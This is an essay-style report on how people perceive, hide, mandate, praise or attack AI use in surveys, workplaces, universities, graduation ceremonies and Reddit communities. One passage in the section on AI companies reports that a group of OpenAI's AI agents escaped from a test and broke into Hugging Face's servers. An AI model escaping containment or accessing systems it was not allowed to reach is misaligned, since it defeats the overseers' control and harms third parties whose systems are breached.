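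The last row could describe a company whose managers reward enthusiasm for AI. Enthusiasts are the largest group of speakers there, although they are only 9% of the staff. Three in ten speakers are still critical, so if nearly everyone in such a company sounds keen, some of them are probably exaggerating. If half of the mixed group spoke and mentioned only what they like about AI, they would add 185 favourable voices to the 81 enthusiasts, against 52 critics, and 84% of what people hear would be favourable. An employee who moved to this company from the group in the second row would think she had met two different populations.

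### A few prolific posters

The example counts each person once, but forum readers see posts, so a few frequent posters can change which side appears to be winning. Suppose that in the first row, 20 of the critics, or 2% of all members, post 30 times each, while everyone else who speaks posts once. Critics then write 91% of the posts. If 20 of the enthusiasts do this instead, enthusiasts write 68% of the posts, although they are only 13% of the people speaking.

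Readers could correct for this by keeping track of who is posting, but they don't seem to do that well. Americans greatly overestimate how many social media users post severely toxic content, apparently because they notice the posts and forget how few people write them. Zerback and Fawzi (2016), in *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?*, found that a fairly small number of online comments considerably changed people's impression of public support for evicting violent immigrants.

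The content of real forums differs from their members' politics in much the same way. On Reddit's largest forum for American politics, Zhao and colleagues classed 74.4% of the content as liberal, while 58.6% of active members said they were liberal. Silence among conservatives could explain the gap, but so could a few liberals who post a lot. The content measure is also imprecise because it is based on the news outlet's politics, and conservatives sometimes post a liberal newspaper's article to complain about it.

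Both processes could make AI look less popular online than it is. The Americans who feel most strongly about AI are mostly against it, and people with strong feelings probably post more. In communities of AI enthusiasts, the same processes would exaggerate support.

### Do people under-report their use of AI?

People who use AI are often penalized when others find out, so they have a good reason to hide it, perhaps even in an anonymous survey. Survey estimates of how many people use AI can differ by 40 percentage points in the same setting. In *Underreporting of AI use*, presented at a conference in April 2026, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas examined whether social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, could explain these differences.

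Researchers surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago using indirect questioning, which asks people about both themselves and others. People who are reluctant to admit something may still answer truthfully about others. About 60% of the students said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The University of Chicago explains that the two figures should be about equal because the respondents and their peers belong to the same population.

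The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Many mentioned shame and said that admitting to AI use would make a student look lazy or unable to do the work alone. One thought students feared expulsion. The team concluded that social desirability bias was a key cause and that surveys underestimate how many students use AI.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Prentice and Miller found the same kind of gap between students' answers about themselves and about others, and took it as evidence that students were wrong about their peers. But the gap alone doesn't show which answer is wrong. One student in the follow-up survey said a small group relies heavily on AI and gives everyone else the impression that most students do. General trouble with percentages is a less likely explanation, since it should have lowered guesses about a common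 habit, not raised them to 90%.

The wording of the question also matters. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of the students said they believed that the *average student* used AI, which is different from saying that 90% of students use it. If 60% of students on a campus use AI, the typical student is a user, and every respondent could correctly say so.

A survey at a liberal arts college found almost no gap between how much students thought their peers used AI and how much students said they used it. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students guessed on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% said they used it at least occasionally. These questions didn't match exactly either, since the second included use outside schoolwork. Students at this college may have felt less ashamed of using AI, or they may have estimated better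 because they were asked for a percentage rather than about an average student.

Students are evidently more willing to admit to plagiarism when they are anonymous. In the pilot study *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), about a third of those who had generated code with AI admitted anonymously to plagiarism, but only one of 15 students invited to an interview about it agreed. The study can't show how many others had plagiarised and denied it.

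The best check would be to compare students' answers with records from their computers or chatbot accounts. Until somebody does this, it's reasonable to think that surveys miss some AI use among students, but not that they miss a third of all users, as a true figure of 90% would imply.

### Hiding AI use at work

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), which covered 47 countries, found that 57% of employees admitted they had not been open about using AI, for example by presenting its output as their own or avoiding saying they had used it. The researchers note that this figure may be too low because of social desirability bias. In a survey of over 1,000 American workers by the software company WalkMe, 48.8% said they had hidden their AI use to avoid judgement (Fortune, 2025). Among top executives the figure was 53.4%, so seniority doesn't seem to remove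 the worry.

British workers seemed less secretive, though the difference may be due to the question they were asked. In HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’*, a third of more than 1,500 workers said they didn't tell senior colleagues that they used AI, and 13% discussed it openly with them. About a quarter thought coworkers would question their ability if they admitted using it.

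People also keep quiet about AI for reasons other than shame. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* describes a survey in which 45% of employees didn't disclose their use. Workers aged 18 to 28 often feared judgement, but older workers commonly said they saw no need to mention it. EMARKETER's *AI at work* reports research by the software company Ivanti in which 36% of the people who kept their use secret liked having a "secret advantage", while 27% didn't want others to question their abilities. People who enjoy an advantage expect colleagues to copy them rather than look down on them. Software companies paid for several of these surveys, so the percentages are rough signs that hiding is common.

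When people hide their AI use, what seems normal lags behind what people actually do. If half of a team uses AI and nobody mentions it, each user may feel like the only one and have more reason to stay quiet.

### Choosing AI when others do

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, tested how other people's behaviour affects regret about using AI. They analysed the answers of 245 people in Britain who imagined being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market report. Some read that staff usually asked an AI tool for advice, and others read that staff usually asked a senior analyst. In the story, the newcomer either followed this custom or went against it, and the client then complained about the report. Participants rated the newcomer's regret on a five-point scale.

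The table gives the average ratings, where 5 is the most regret.

| What the newcomer did | Using AI was normal | Asking an analyst was normal |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 3.90 | 4.32 |
| Asked an analyst | 3.25 | 3.19 |
| Extra regret from using AI | 0.65 | 1.13 |

Using AI caused more regret in both kinds of firm, but the difference was a little over half as large where AI was normal. Earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu had found that a norm in favour of algorithms could reverse people's aversion to algorithms, but Kornowicz and colleagues found that it only weakened the aversion. Whether the newcomer had learnt the custom from a manager or from colleagues made no significant difference.

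Going against the custom affected regret much more for those who used AI than for those who avoided it. A newcomer who asked the analyst felt about the same regret whatever the others did. This may be partly because it is easier to blame an analyst than a chatbot for bad advice. If so, a norm in favour of AI would make using it feel safer, but would not make people regret quietly choosing not to use it.

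The participants didn't choose what the newcomer did, and the report always failed, so the experiment can't show how people feel when AI does the job well. Regret is also a private feeling, and nobody in the story criticised the newcomer.

### Guessing what others think of AI

People may misjudge others' attitudes to AI as well as their use of it. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports an online survey and three laboratory experiments with 1,070 participants in all. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this lowered their own intention to adopt it. One would expect such underestimation if critics do most of the talking, but it may also have occurred because many people like to think they are more open to new things than the average person.

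In the research on AI-assisted messages that PsyPost describes, people expected others to use such tools more often than they would themselves. Combined with the finding about attitudes, this suggests that people think everybody else uses AI but few approve of it. Someone who believed this would feel pressure to use AI but see a risk in defending it.

Fear of the reaction may be exaggerated too. In *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025) found that people expected their political allies to judge them more harshly for changing their minds than the allies did. Dolan (2026) notes in *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* that this fear leads people to hide their new views. An opponent of AI who has come to like it for some tasks could make the same mistake about her friends. The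 research wasn't about AI, though, and she may be right to worry if her friends' opposition is a strong moral conviction.

### Could the polls be distorted too?

If people misreport their AI use to look good, they might also misreport their opinion of AI. Whether they overstate or understate their support should depend on what they think is acceptable. Someone who believes that most people dislike AI has a reason to hide her enthusiasm, which would make the public look more negative than it is. An employee who fills in a company survey after the chief executive has praised AI has a reason to hide her doubts. The evidence that people underestimate others' approval of AI weakly suggests that respondents to national polls hide enthusiasm.

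The distortion is unlikely to be large enough to reverse Pew's result. Most of Pew's panel members answer online, with no interviewer to impress. Even if ten of the 37 points in the "equally concerned and excited" group were people who hid their enthusiasm, the concerned would still lead by 52% to 19%. The Ipsos poll, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, is more vulnerable. The two sides would be tied if about one in eight of those who answered "bad" secretly thought the opposite. It still seems unlikely that so many people would mislead a pollster about a subject that few of them rank among their main concerns.

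Survey answers about AI use are probably less reliable than answers about opinions of AI, because admitting use can imply laziness or cheating. As with opinions, people may understate or overstate their use. A student may deny using a chatbot that she opens every day, while an office worker whose employer demands AI use may claim to use it more than she does.

Pollsters could test for hidden approval of AI with a list experiment. Half of the respondents would see three unrelated statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half would see the same three plus "AI is good for society". If the averages were 1.50 and 1.95, the difference would imply that about 45% agree with the extra statement, though no individual would have revealed an answer. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error would be roughly 8 points, so the method would detect only a large distortion. *The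 Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of such techniques, also warns that they can confuse respondents or make a subject seem more sensitive.

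## What workers report about using, praising or refusing AI

Participants in experiments rate strangers, but an illustrator who refuses to use an image generator has to keep working with their manager afterwards. Surveys and interviews show how workers deal with such situations, though most of these studies cover using AI and far fewer cover praising or criticising it.

### Visual artists

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 35 at a professional convention or through artists they trusted. The other 343 came from online communities and had to show a portfolio or other evidence of professional work. Three-quarters of the artists made their living mainly from art, and more than half lived in the United States.

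Nearly all the artists disliked generative AI, and 92% disliked it strongly. Although 88% never made images with it, 45% came across AI-generated images in their work every day. Some clients, for example, send an artist an AI-generated picture and ask for something based on it.

The artists chose to take part, which affects some of these percentages more than others. If artists who dislike AI were ten times as likely to respond as those who don't, the 99% who disliked it in the survey would correspond to about 91% of all artists. But if artists who never use AI were ten times as likely to respond as those who do, the 85% who never used it would correspond to only about 36%. So dislike of AI is probably very common among artists even if the sample is badly skewed, but it is much less certain that most of them never use it. The size of the bias is unknown, but two-thirds of participants identified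 as LGBTQ+, far more than in the general population, which suggests that the survey reached a particular part of the profession.

About a third of the artists said their superiors or clients encouraged them to use AI, a third said they discouraged it, and a third said neither. The artists who were discouraged were mostly freelancers or people who dealt directly with clients, who worried about copyright, quality and their own reputation. Those who were encouraged tended to have formal jobs, where managers hoped AI would save time. One animator wrote that AI was so strongly encouraged that it "feels mandatory". A third of the artists also said they now had less time to finish their work, which could push them toward AI even if nobody mentioned it.

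An artist who gives in to one employer's pressure to use AI may lose work with another. One illustrator said that art directors blacklist anyone they catch with AI art, and called getting caught "a death sentence" in any serious field. The survey can't show how often art directors do this. Refusing AI can also be good for business. A comics artist said that many clients chose them partly because the artist doesn't use generative AI, and many conventions ban AI from the areas where artists sell their work.

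The survey shows less clearly what happens to artists who argue about AI at work. One designer wrote that disagreement over it had caused tension with managers, and that they now "often dance around the topic". By contrast, an artist at a tattoo shop described the shop as vocally opposed to AI, although not everyone there was. Of the artists surveyed, 57% felt that AI had reduced their individual bargaining power, so many may think it is too risky to object.

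### Game developers

The Game Developers Conference, an annual trade event, surveyed about 2,300 people in the video game industry for its 2026 *State of the Game Industry* report. Of those surveyed, 52% thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. Some 36% said they used it in their work.

The game workers were more than twice as likely to use AI as the artists in the Jiang survey, probably in part because many game workers are programmers or work in marketing. The conference's respondents volunteered, so changes in who answered could explain some of the rise in negative views, but probably not all of a rise from 18% to 52% in two years.

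These figures don't show how many developers use AI despite thinking it is bad for the industry. The two groups almost certainly overlap, but 36% and 52% add up to less than 100%, so the percentages alone don't prove it. The figures also don't show how developers treat a colleague who defends AI, since someone can believe that AI is hurting the games industry and still get on well with a programmer who likes it.

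### Employers who require AI

Some employers have made using AI a condition of doing well at work, or even of keeping a job. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that "reflexive AI usage" was a baseline expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. That June, Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, an executive at Microsoft, had told managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and that they should consider it when assessing staff.

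Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in August 2025 that he had told engineers to sign up for AI coding tools by the end of the week. He then met those who hadn't and fired the ones who had no good reason.

Armstrong demanded that engineers use AI tools, whatever they thought of them. An engineer who signed up would have met the demand even if he complained about the tools, and admiring AI would not have excused ignoring the message. In a company like this, people who object to AI on principle are in a worse position than people who merely think it overrated, because the objectors can't comply without acting against their beliefs.

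These companies may not be typical. Chief executives who make AI compulsory often say so publicly, partly to impress investors, while those who leave the choice to staff have no such policy to announce. Well-documented cases of employers dismissing people solely for criticising AI are harder to find than cases of employers demanding its use. Such dismissals may be rare, but an employer who wanted to get rid of a critic would probably give another reason.

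### Office workers who hide their use

In the surveys described earlier, about half of workers said they had hidden their use of AI or not been open about it. To explore why people do this, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, including an accountant, a trainee solicitor and two software engineers. Their paper, *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, distinguishes "concealment", hiding AI use for fear of being judged, from "critique", removing the signs of AI because they think its work isn't good enough.

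The trainee solicitor hid her AI use because she thought that older colleagues looked down on AI and would ask why she didn't use books, so it was "best not to agitate them". A marketing coordinator worried that her colleagues might consider AI inaccurate or unethical, though she had never heard any of them say so. A data analyst assumed only junior staff like him used AI until he found out his boss did too. Both the coordinator and the analyst had to guess at other people's views and habits because nobody discussed them, which is how pluralistic ignorance can arise.

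Other workers were proud of how well they hid their AI use. A university lecturer used the guidelines for spotting AI in students' essays to keep words such as "delves" and "underscores" out of his own writing. A social media manager used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet and didn't tell her. "She thought I was a genius," he said. He got the kind of credit that people in the experiments withheld from AI users, but only because she didn't know he had used AI.

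Some workers kept quiet about using AI for reasons unrelated to their reputation. A software engineer said nobody at his company cared how people got the job done. A professor of digital business said she didn't talk about AI for the same reason she didn't talk about Excel. So the share of workers who don't mention using AI is a poor measure of how many are afraid to mention it.

Two of the workers spoke up. A woman who writes bids for contracts teased colleagues when she could tell they had pasted in text from ChatGPT, but took care to sound as if she was joking. She used AI herself, so she was objecting to careless use of it. A human resources officer encouraged her supervisor, who wasn't keen on AI, to persuade his bosses to adopt it. The supervisor still checked her AI-assisted work with her, so arguing for AI doesn't seem to have ruined their working relationship.

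Xia and colleagues interviewed only regular AI users and left out people whose organisations banned AI, so their study can't show how offices treat those who refuse it. The interviews took place in December 2024 and January 2025, when many employers hadn't yet decided on their AI rules. A cybersecurity engineer said she wouldn't admit to her daily use of AI while her company's policy was still a draft. She might feel freer to discuss it once the policy was final.

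### Students who judge others and themselves

People can be embarrassed about using AI even when they are allowed to. For *Stuck in a Spiral* (Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues, 2026), trained undergraduates interviewed 19 computing students at four American universities between July and November 2025. All the students used AI, most of them daily. They closed browser tabs, dimmed their screens or switched windows when a professor walked behind them. Some considered AI use cheating even in courses that allowed it.

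One student said that she quietly judged classmates who used ChatGPT, and that she would not want to use it in front of strangers because she expected them to judge her the same way. Another student felt "caught red-handed" when a classmate in the next seat noticed the AI and asked about it. A third felt ashamed when a sister said, "Oh no, not that."

One student described a teacher who had used AI to help him come up with ideas. "All the students would shame him", the student said, and this made it nerve-wracking to discuss AI around them. The hostility was public, and it discouraged someone who used AI from talking about it. But this is one student's account of one class, and "all the students" can't be quite right if the student telling the story was uncomfortable with the shaming.

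Shame did little to stop these students from using AI. Several said they felt bad and resolved to stop, then used it again at the next deadline. If this is common, a group that condemns AI use may lead its members to hide it better rather than use it less.

Hamilton and colleagues sometimes attribute shame to AI when it may have another source. They describe one student as avoiding a professor's office hours because she was ashamed of using AI. But the student said that the professor seemed to know she was struggling, that it was hard to talk to him in person, and that she had therefore turned to AI. She may have been ashamed of needing help, as students were long before chatbots existed. The interviewers also asked about moments when someone had seen the students using AI, which is likely to bring embarrassing moments to mind.

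### Graduate students and the question of authorship

Researchers have an additional worry because their careers depend on others believing that their ideas are their own. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate student researchers at an American university. All but one used language models such as ChatGPT. Seventeen talked about stigma, and 15 said they told some people about their use but not others.

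One student compared being known to use ChatGPT to wearing a "scarlet letter", because colleagues might decide that an idea wasn't really the student's. This differs from being accused of laziness, because a student could spend weeks checking and rewriting a model's output and still face doubts about who had the idea.

How much the students said about their AI use depended on who was listening. One told friends in a bar about using AI to translate something, but didn't tell colleagues in the laboratory about using it to write scripts, not knowing what they would think. Sixteen students said they had no official policy to guide them, which left them to guess how others would react.

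A doctoral student from Burma, by contrast, defended AI openly. The student described using ChatGPT in the methods section of a qualifying paper, included screenshots, and compared the tool to a calculator or statistical software. The student also argued that scholars with good ideas but weak English had long been shut out of academic publishing, and that AI could help them publish. Some professors objected, and according to the student, one who rejected any use of an AI model lost their place on the examining board. The student also reports now helping to write the department's AI policy.

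The examiner's removal is a rare example of someone losing a role after objecting to AI. But only the student's account is public, and the department may have replaced the examiner because someone who rejects a paper's method in advance can't assess it fairly. The student's success may also have depended on the argument about language. A native speaker who defended AI because it saved time might have received less sympathy.

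Viana and colleagues interpret the students' continued use of AI as a response to coercion, but they go too far when they describe it as mandatory. Seventeen students mentioned their institution's demands, and one said of the competition for jobs, "if you're not doing it, somebody else is". But one participant didn't use AI at all, and another worked in a laboratory that had recently banned it for writing. Students also said that AI saved them hours of tedious work. Many seem to have been both under pressure and glad of the help.

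### AI companies as workplaces

At companies that build AI, warning about its dangers can be part of the job. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details.

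Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The company had brought in METR to investigate how a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The three also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

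Six weeks later, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen other people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

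Neither case can establish that the dismissals were punishment for holding a view, or that Axios's sources stayed anonymous out of fear. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers was about what they did with information, so their opinions can't be separated from their conduct. A fair comparison would need employees who shared similar information without criticising the company, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether there were any or how it treated them.

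Other people in the industry have voiced serious worries about safety under their own names. Mills notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development. In September, the head of alignment at Anthropic, who works on making AI systems behave as intended, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Evidently, being worried about AI is not enough to get someone fired at these companies. But senior people may be able to say things that would get others into trouble, and calling for limits on the whole industry is easier than criticising one's own employer.

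Axios's anonymous sources may have feared retaliation, but may also have signed confidentiality agreements that would apply whatever they thought of AI. People who talk to a reporter are also likely to be unhappier than their colleagues, so two dozen of them can't show how common their views are. Most of these critics have chosen to work on AI, and some object only to releasing particular models too soon, which makes them different from an illustrator who refuses to use an image generator.

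### Speakers at graduation ceremonies

Audiences at several American graduation ceremonies in 2026 booed speakers who praised AI. Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) describes how the audience at the University of Central Florida on 8 May began booing Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, almost as soon as she called AI "the next industrial revolution". The next day, graduates at Middle Tennessee State University booed the record executive Scott Borchetta when he said that AI was changing how people produce music, and he told them to "deal with it".

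Caulfield's speech provides the best evidence that graduates were reacting to AI and not just to the speaker. Fortune (2026) reports that they cheered when she said AI had not been a factor in people's lives only a few years ago, then jeered when she added that its capabilities were now in the palm of their hands. The speaker and audience were the same both times, so dislike of executives can't explain the change.

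Graduates at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, after he praised AI. But students were also protesting about his record, according to University Herald's *University of Arizona Students Boo Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026), so some of them might have booed him whatever he talked about.

Speakers who sided with people against AI got a much warmer reception. At Grand Valley State University, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak told graduates that they all had AI, meaning "actual intelligence". Mantella (2026), who was on stage, recalls the cheering in *Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak’s affirmation of humans over AI. Leaders, pay attention*. At Harvard, the comedian Ronny Chieng told students that their mission was to "destroy AI". General (2026) reports loud applause in *Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard*. But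 Wozniak was complimenting the graduates and Chieng was telling jokes, and audiences usually enjoy both.

The booing fits the growing concern about AI that Pew has found among adults under 30. It doesn't show that most graduates were hostile, because a few hundred people can make a large arena sound angry even if everyone else is quiet. Reporters are also more likely to write about a speech that students boo than one they ignore. General writes that a pro-AI message had shaped many graduation speeches that year, and some of those speakers presumably weren't booed.

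Unlike most of the office workers and students in the interview studies, these speakers were expressing a view of AI, but they faced few consequences for it. Link and Phelan's definition of stigma requires that the people imposing it have power over the target, and graduates have no power over a property executive's career. A junior designer who made the same speech to colleagues might get a politer response but later be invited to join fewer of their projects.

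### Which jobs penalise which position

The table summarises what the cases and surveys suggest about each kind of workplace. A question mark means the evidence is too limited for even a tentative answer.

| Workplace | Using AI | Refusing to use AI | Criticising AI | Praising AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance illustration, publishing | Can cost commissions | Can attract clients | Probably safe | Probably risky |
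| Art and design jobs in large companies | Often expected | Can strain relations with managers | Can strain relations with managers | ? |
| Technology companies that require AI | Expected | Can cost a job | ? | Probably safe |
| University courses and laboratories | Often embarrassing | Usually accepted | Mixed | Mixed |
| Companies that build AI | Routine | ? | Depends on who speaks and how | Probably safe |

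The pressure on workers to use or avoid AI seems to depend more on who pays them than on their occupation. In the Jiang survey, illustrators who sold to publishers and those who worked for large corporations often had similar opinions but faced opposite pressures. Clients who pay for human work have a reason to punish AI use, while employers who pay for output have a reason to demand it. A freelancer with both kinds of client may have to satisfy both at once.

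The evidence about using and refusing AI is stronger than the evidence about praising and criticising it. The artists' reports, the interviews and the experiments on AI users all point to a risk of losing standing for using AI in some settings, and employers' own statements make clear that refusing it can hurt workers in others. The entries on criticism and praise rest mainly on single cases or on inference from how people treat AI use, and a few good studies could overturn them. Researchers could ask random samples of workers in several occupations whether they had used, refused, praised or criticised AI at work, and what happened next. Asking about lost contracts, promotions and friendships would reveal more than asking whether people felt judged.

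## How hobby and creative communities treat AI and those who take sides

The moderators of a painting forum can delete a member's pictures and ban the member. Other members can insult that person, vote down their posts or stop buying their work. Much of the evidence about hobby and creative communities comes from Reddit, where volunteers run thousands of separate forums, called subreddits, and write many of the rules.

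### What the rules allow

Few subreddits have a rule about AI. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues collected subreddits' rules in July 2023 and November 2024 for *AI Rules?* (2024). The number of subreddits with an AI rule more than doubled in that time, but was still only 1.2% of the total. Many subreddits had no written rules, and among the roughly 100,000 that did, about 4% mentioned AI. Among the largest 1% of subreddits the share was 17%, so people who mostly visit big forums come across these rules fairly often.

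AI rules were most common in communities about art and celebrities, and less common in those where people support each other. The moderators who wrote them most often cited concerns about quality and authenticity. A moderator can have both concerns without objecting to AI in principle. A forum for photographs of actors, for example, might ban AI images for the same reason it bans doctored photographs.

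Art subreddits are much stricter about AI than Reddit as a whole. Of the 57 in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024), 24 banned AI images, 33 didn't mention them and none explicitly allowed them. Users admitted that an image was AI-generated in 4,458 posts in the subreddits with bans, compared with 1,540 in the others. This may be because moderators wrote the bans in response to the number of AI images arriving, or because the subreddits with bans are busier.

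In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues sorted 80 creative subreddits into four types by how their rules treat AI. Some ban AI-generated work, even if AI produced only part of it, and may permanently ban people who post it. Some allow it on conditions, such as a label or a limit of one AI post per member per week. Some exist for AI art and have rules designed for it, and the rest don't mention AI in their rules.

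A few of the conditional rules restrict opinions as well as pictures. Some forums accept posts about AI but prohibit arguing over whether AI art is art. A member there can use AI openly and still get into trouble for defending or attacking it. Such a rule doesn't show which side the moderators agree with, since they can reasonably ban both sides of a quarrel they are tired of.

In r/aiArt, a subreddit for AI art, members may not question whether someone made an image with AI. That question is an accusation in most art forums, but where nearly everybody uses AI it is more likely to be a taunt. Another subreddit, r/aianimeart, accepts only AI-generated pictures, and r/midjourney accepts only those from one image generator. Both rules exclude hand-drawn pictures, but they keep the forums on topic and are not a sign of contempt for illustrators.

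Rules against AI can also affect people who have nothing to do with it. The moderators of r/painting and r/drawing prohibit low-effort questions such as "What style is this?", which members often suspect are meant to collect training material for AI. A beginner who just wants to know the style has to ask elsewhere.

### Insults between the two camps

The largest study of hostility over AI is *Anti-AI in the Wild*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). The researchers collected 931,640 posts made in 25 subreddits between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. Twenty-one of the subreddits were devoted to opposing, supporting or debating AI, and four were large general ones, such as r/ChatGPT. A language model labelled a post "toxic" if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave the discussion. The model also identified the target of each toxic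 post.

In the communities devoted to the dispute, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones.

| Type of community | Subreddits | Posts analysed | Toxic posts | Main target, as a share of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 4 | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI, 67.2% |
| Anti-AI | 15 | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support AI, 46.5% |
| Mixed | 2 | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally, roughly 40% each |
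| General | 4 | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies, 67.5% |

Toxic posts ranged from calling AI's critics clueless to saying that people who promote AI deserve to die. About 24% of all posts in pro-AI communities attacked AI's opponents, while about 14% of those in anti-AI communities attacked its supporters (calculated by multiplying the last two columns).

The higher rate of toxic posts on the pro-AI side largely reflects one subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt, which supplied 94% of the pro-AI posts. There, 37.2% of posts were toxic, compared with 9.8% in the other three pro-AI subreddits combined. When Zhang and colleagues gave each subreddit equal weight, the difference between the two sides could easily have been due to chance, so the data don't establish that AI's supporters are ruder than its opponents. Because the anti-AI communities are larger, they also produced more attacks on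 supporters in total (about 5,600) than the pro-AI communities did on opponents (about 3,450).

The subject of a forum may explain much of the difference in targets. People go to r/DefendingAIArt to answer critics, so they write about critics. Opponents of AI can instead complain about pictures, robots or companies. In r/clankers, for example, which takes its name from an insult for robots, 84% of toxic posts attacked AI systems. But in the three largest anti-AI communities, about half of toxic posts attacked people who support AI. Such attacks are consistent with affective polarisation over AI. Some of the attacks on critics may also be do-gooder derogation, though the posts don't show whether the people who wrote them felt judged.

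The model's total counts are more reliable than its individual labels. Three researchers read 382 posts from the dispute communities and judged 105 of them toxic. The model flagged 108, but it missed 22 of the posts they had judged toxic and flagged 25 they had not. In a sample from the general communities, the model flagged 3.1% of posts and the researchers 1.8%, so the true gap between the two kinds of community is probably wider than the headline figures. The model's choice of exact target often differed from the researchers', but it confused the two camps in only 5 of the 88 posts that both had called toxic.

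A bigger limitation is that the researchers analysed only titles and text, and about half of the posts in the dispute communities had no text beyond the title. They removed these, along with very short and deleted posts, which left about 335,600 posts, including 39% of those from the dispute communities. Many of the excluded posts would have been pictures or memes, which can be just as insulting as text. Some of the worst insults may also be missing because moderators had already deleted them.

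The study also excludes comments, where people would respond to someone who had just defended or attacked AI. A post that mocks "AI bros" is usually addressed to readers who already dislike them. The 30.0% therefore measures how the camps talk about each other, often among themselves, not how often people are abused for voicing a position. Zhang and colleagues also chose these communities because they were devoted to the dispute, so it is unsurprising that people are ruder in r/FuckAI than in r/ChatGPT.

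Most people in these subreddits never posted anything toxic. Of the 175,246 posters in the whole collection, 11.4% did so at least once. The share was 7.6% among those who posted once and 72.9% among those who posted more than 100 times. People who post more have more chances to be rude, but this also means that the prolific posters who make one side look bigger than it is have often insulted somebody.

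The dispute grew much faster than it became more toxic. The number of usable posts in the dispute communities rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. The share of toxic posts rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, then stayed between 27% and 35% every month. In March 2025, when people posted huge numbers of AI pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, the number of posts in these communities more than doubled, but the toxic share barely changed. The mix of targets changed gradually throughout the period, with no sudden shift after any one event.

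Each side has also used Reddit's moderation tools against the other. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. In 2026 a member of a pro-AI subreddit asked why it didn't have a bot to ban members of anti-AI ones. Bans like these are based on which forums people join, so someone who joined a pro-AI forum to argue with its members could be banned from an anti-AI one as a supporter.

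### What an anti-AI slogan refers to

Hostile slogans are harder to interpret than insults aimed at a named group. Luccioni and LaCroix, whose paper takes its title from "F\*ck AI", point out that protesters using that slogan carry pictures of killer robots and surveillance cameras, and figures on how much water chatbots use. Vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal.

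Luccioni and LaCroix describe the mood as a moral panic. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account of moral panics, the media and public figures exaggerate a threat and blame it on a disreputable group, the "folk devils". Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the panic over AI is unusual because the heads of AI companies help to spread it, and because its target is an imaginary, all-powerful machine instead of a group of people.

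The second of these claims doesn't fit the largest anti-AI forums, where toxic posts most often target people. AI's supporters are hardly a marginalised group, but an illustrators' forum can still treat them as folk devils. The word "panic" is also contestable, since an illustrator who has lost half her commissions isn't exaggerating a threat.

Luccioni and LaCroix analyse the words but don't ask anyone what they meant by them, though the setting often makes this clear. "F\*ck AI" on the fence of a building site is about the data centre being built there. Under a picture in an art forum, it is about image generators, and probably about the person who posted the picture. On a T-shirt it could mean almost anything, which may be why people with different grievances wear it. This vagueness can also cause misunderstandings. A woman who uses a chatbot to check her grammar may think that a friend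 wearing the T-shirt despises her, when the friend only objects to image generators.

### Accusations, true and false

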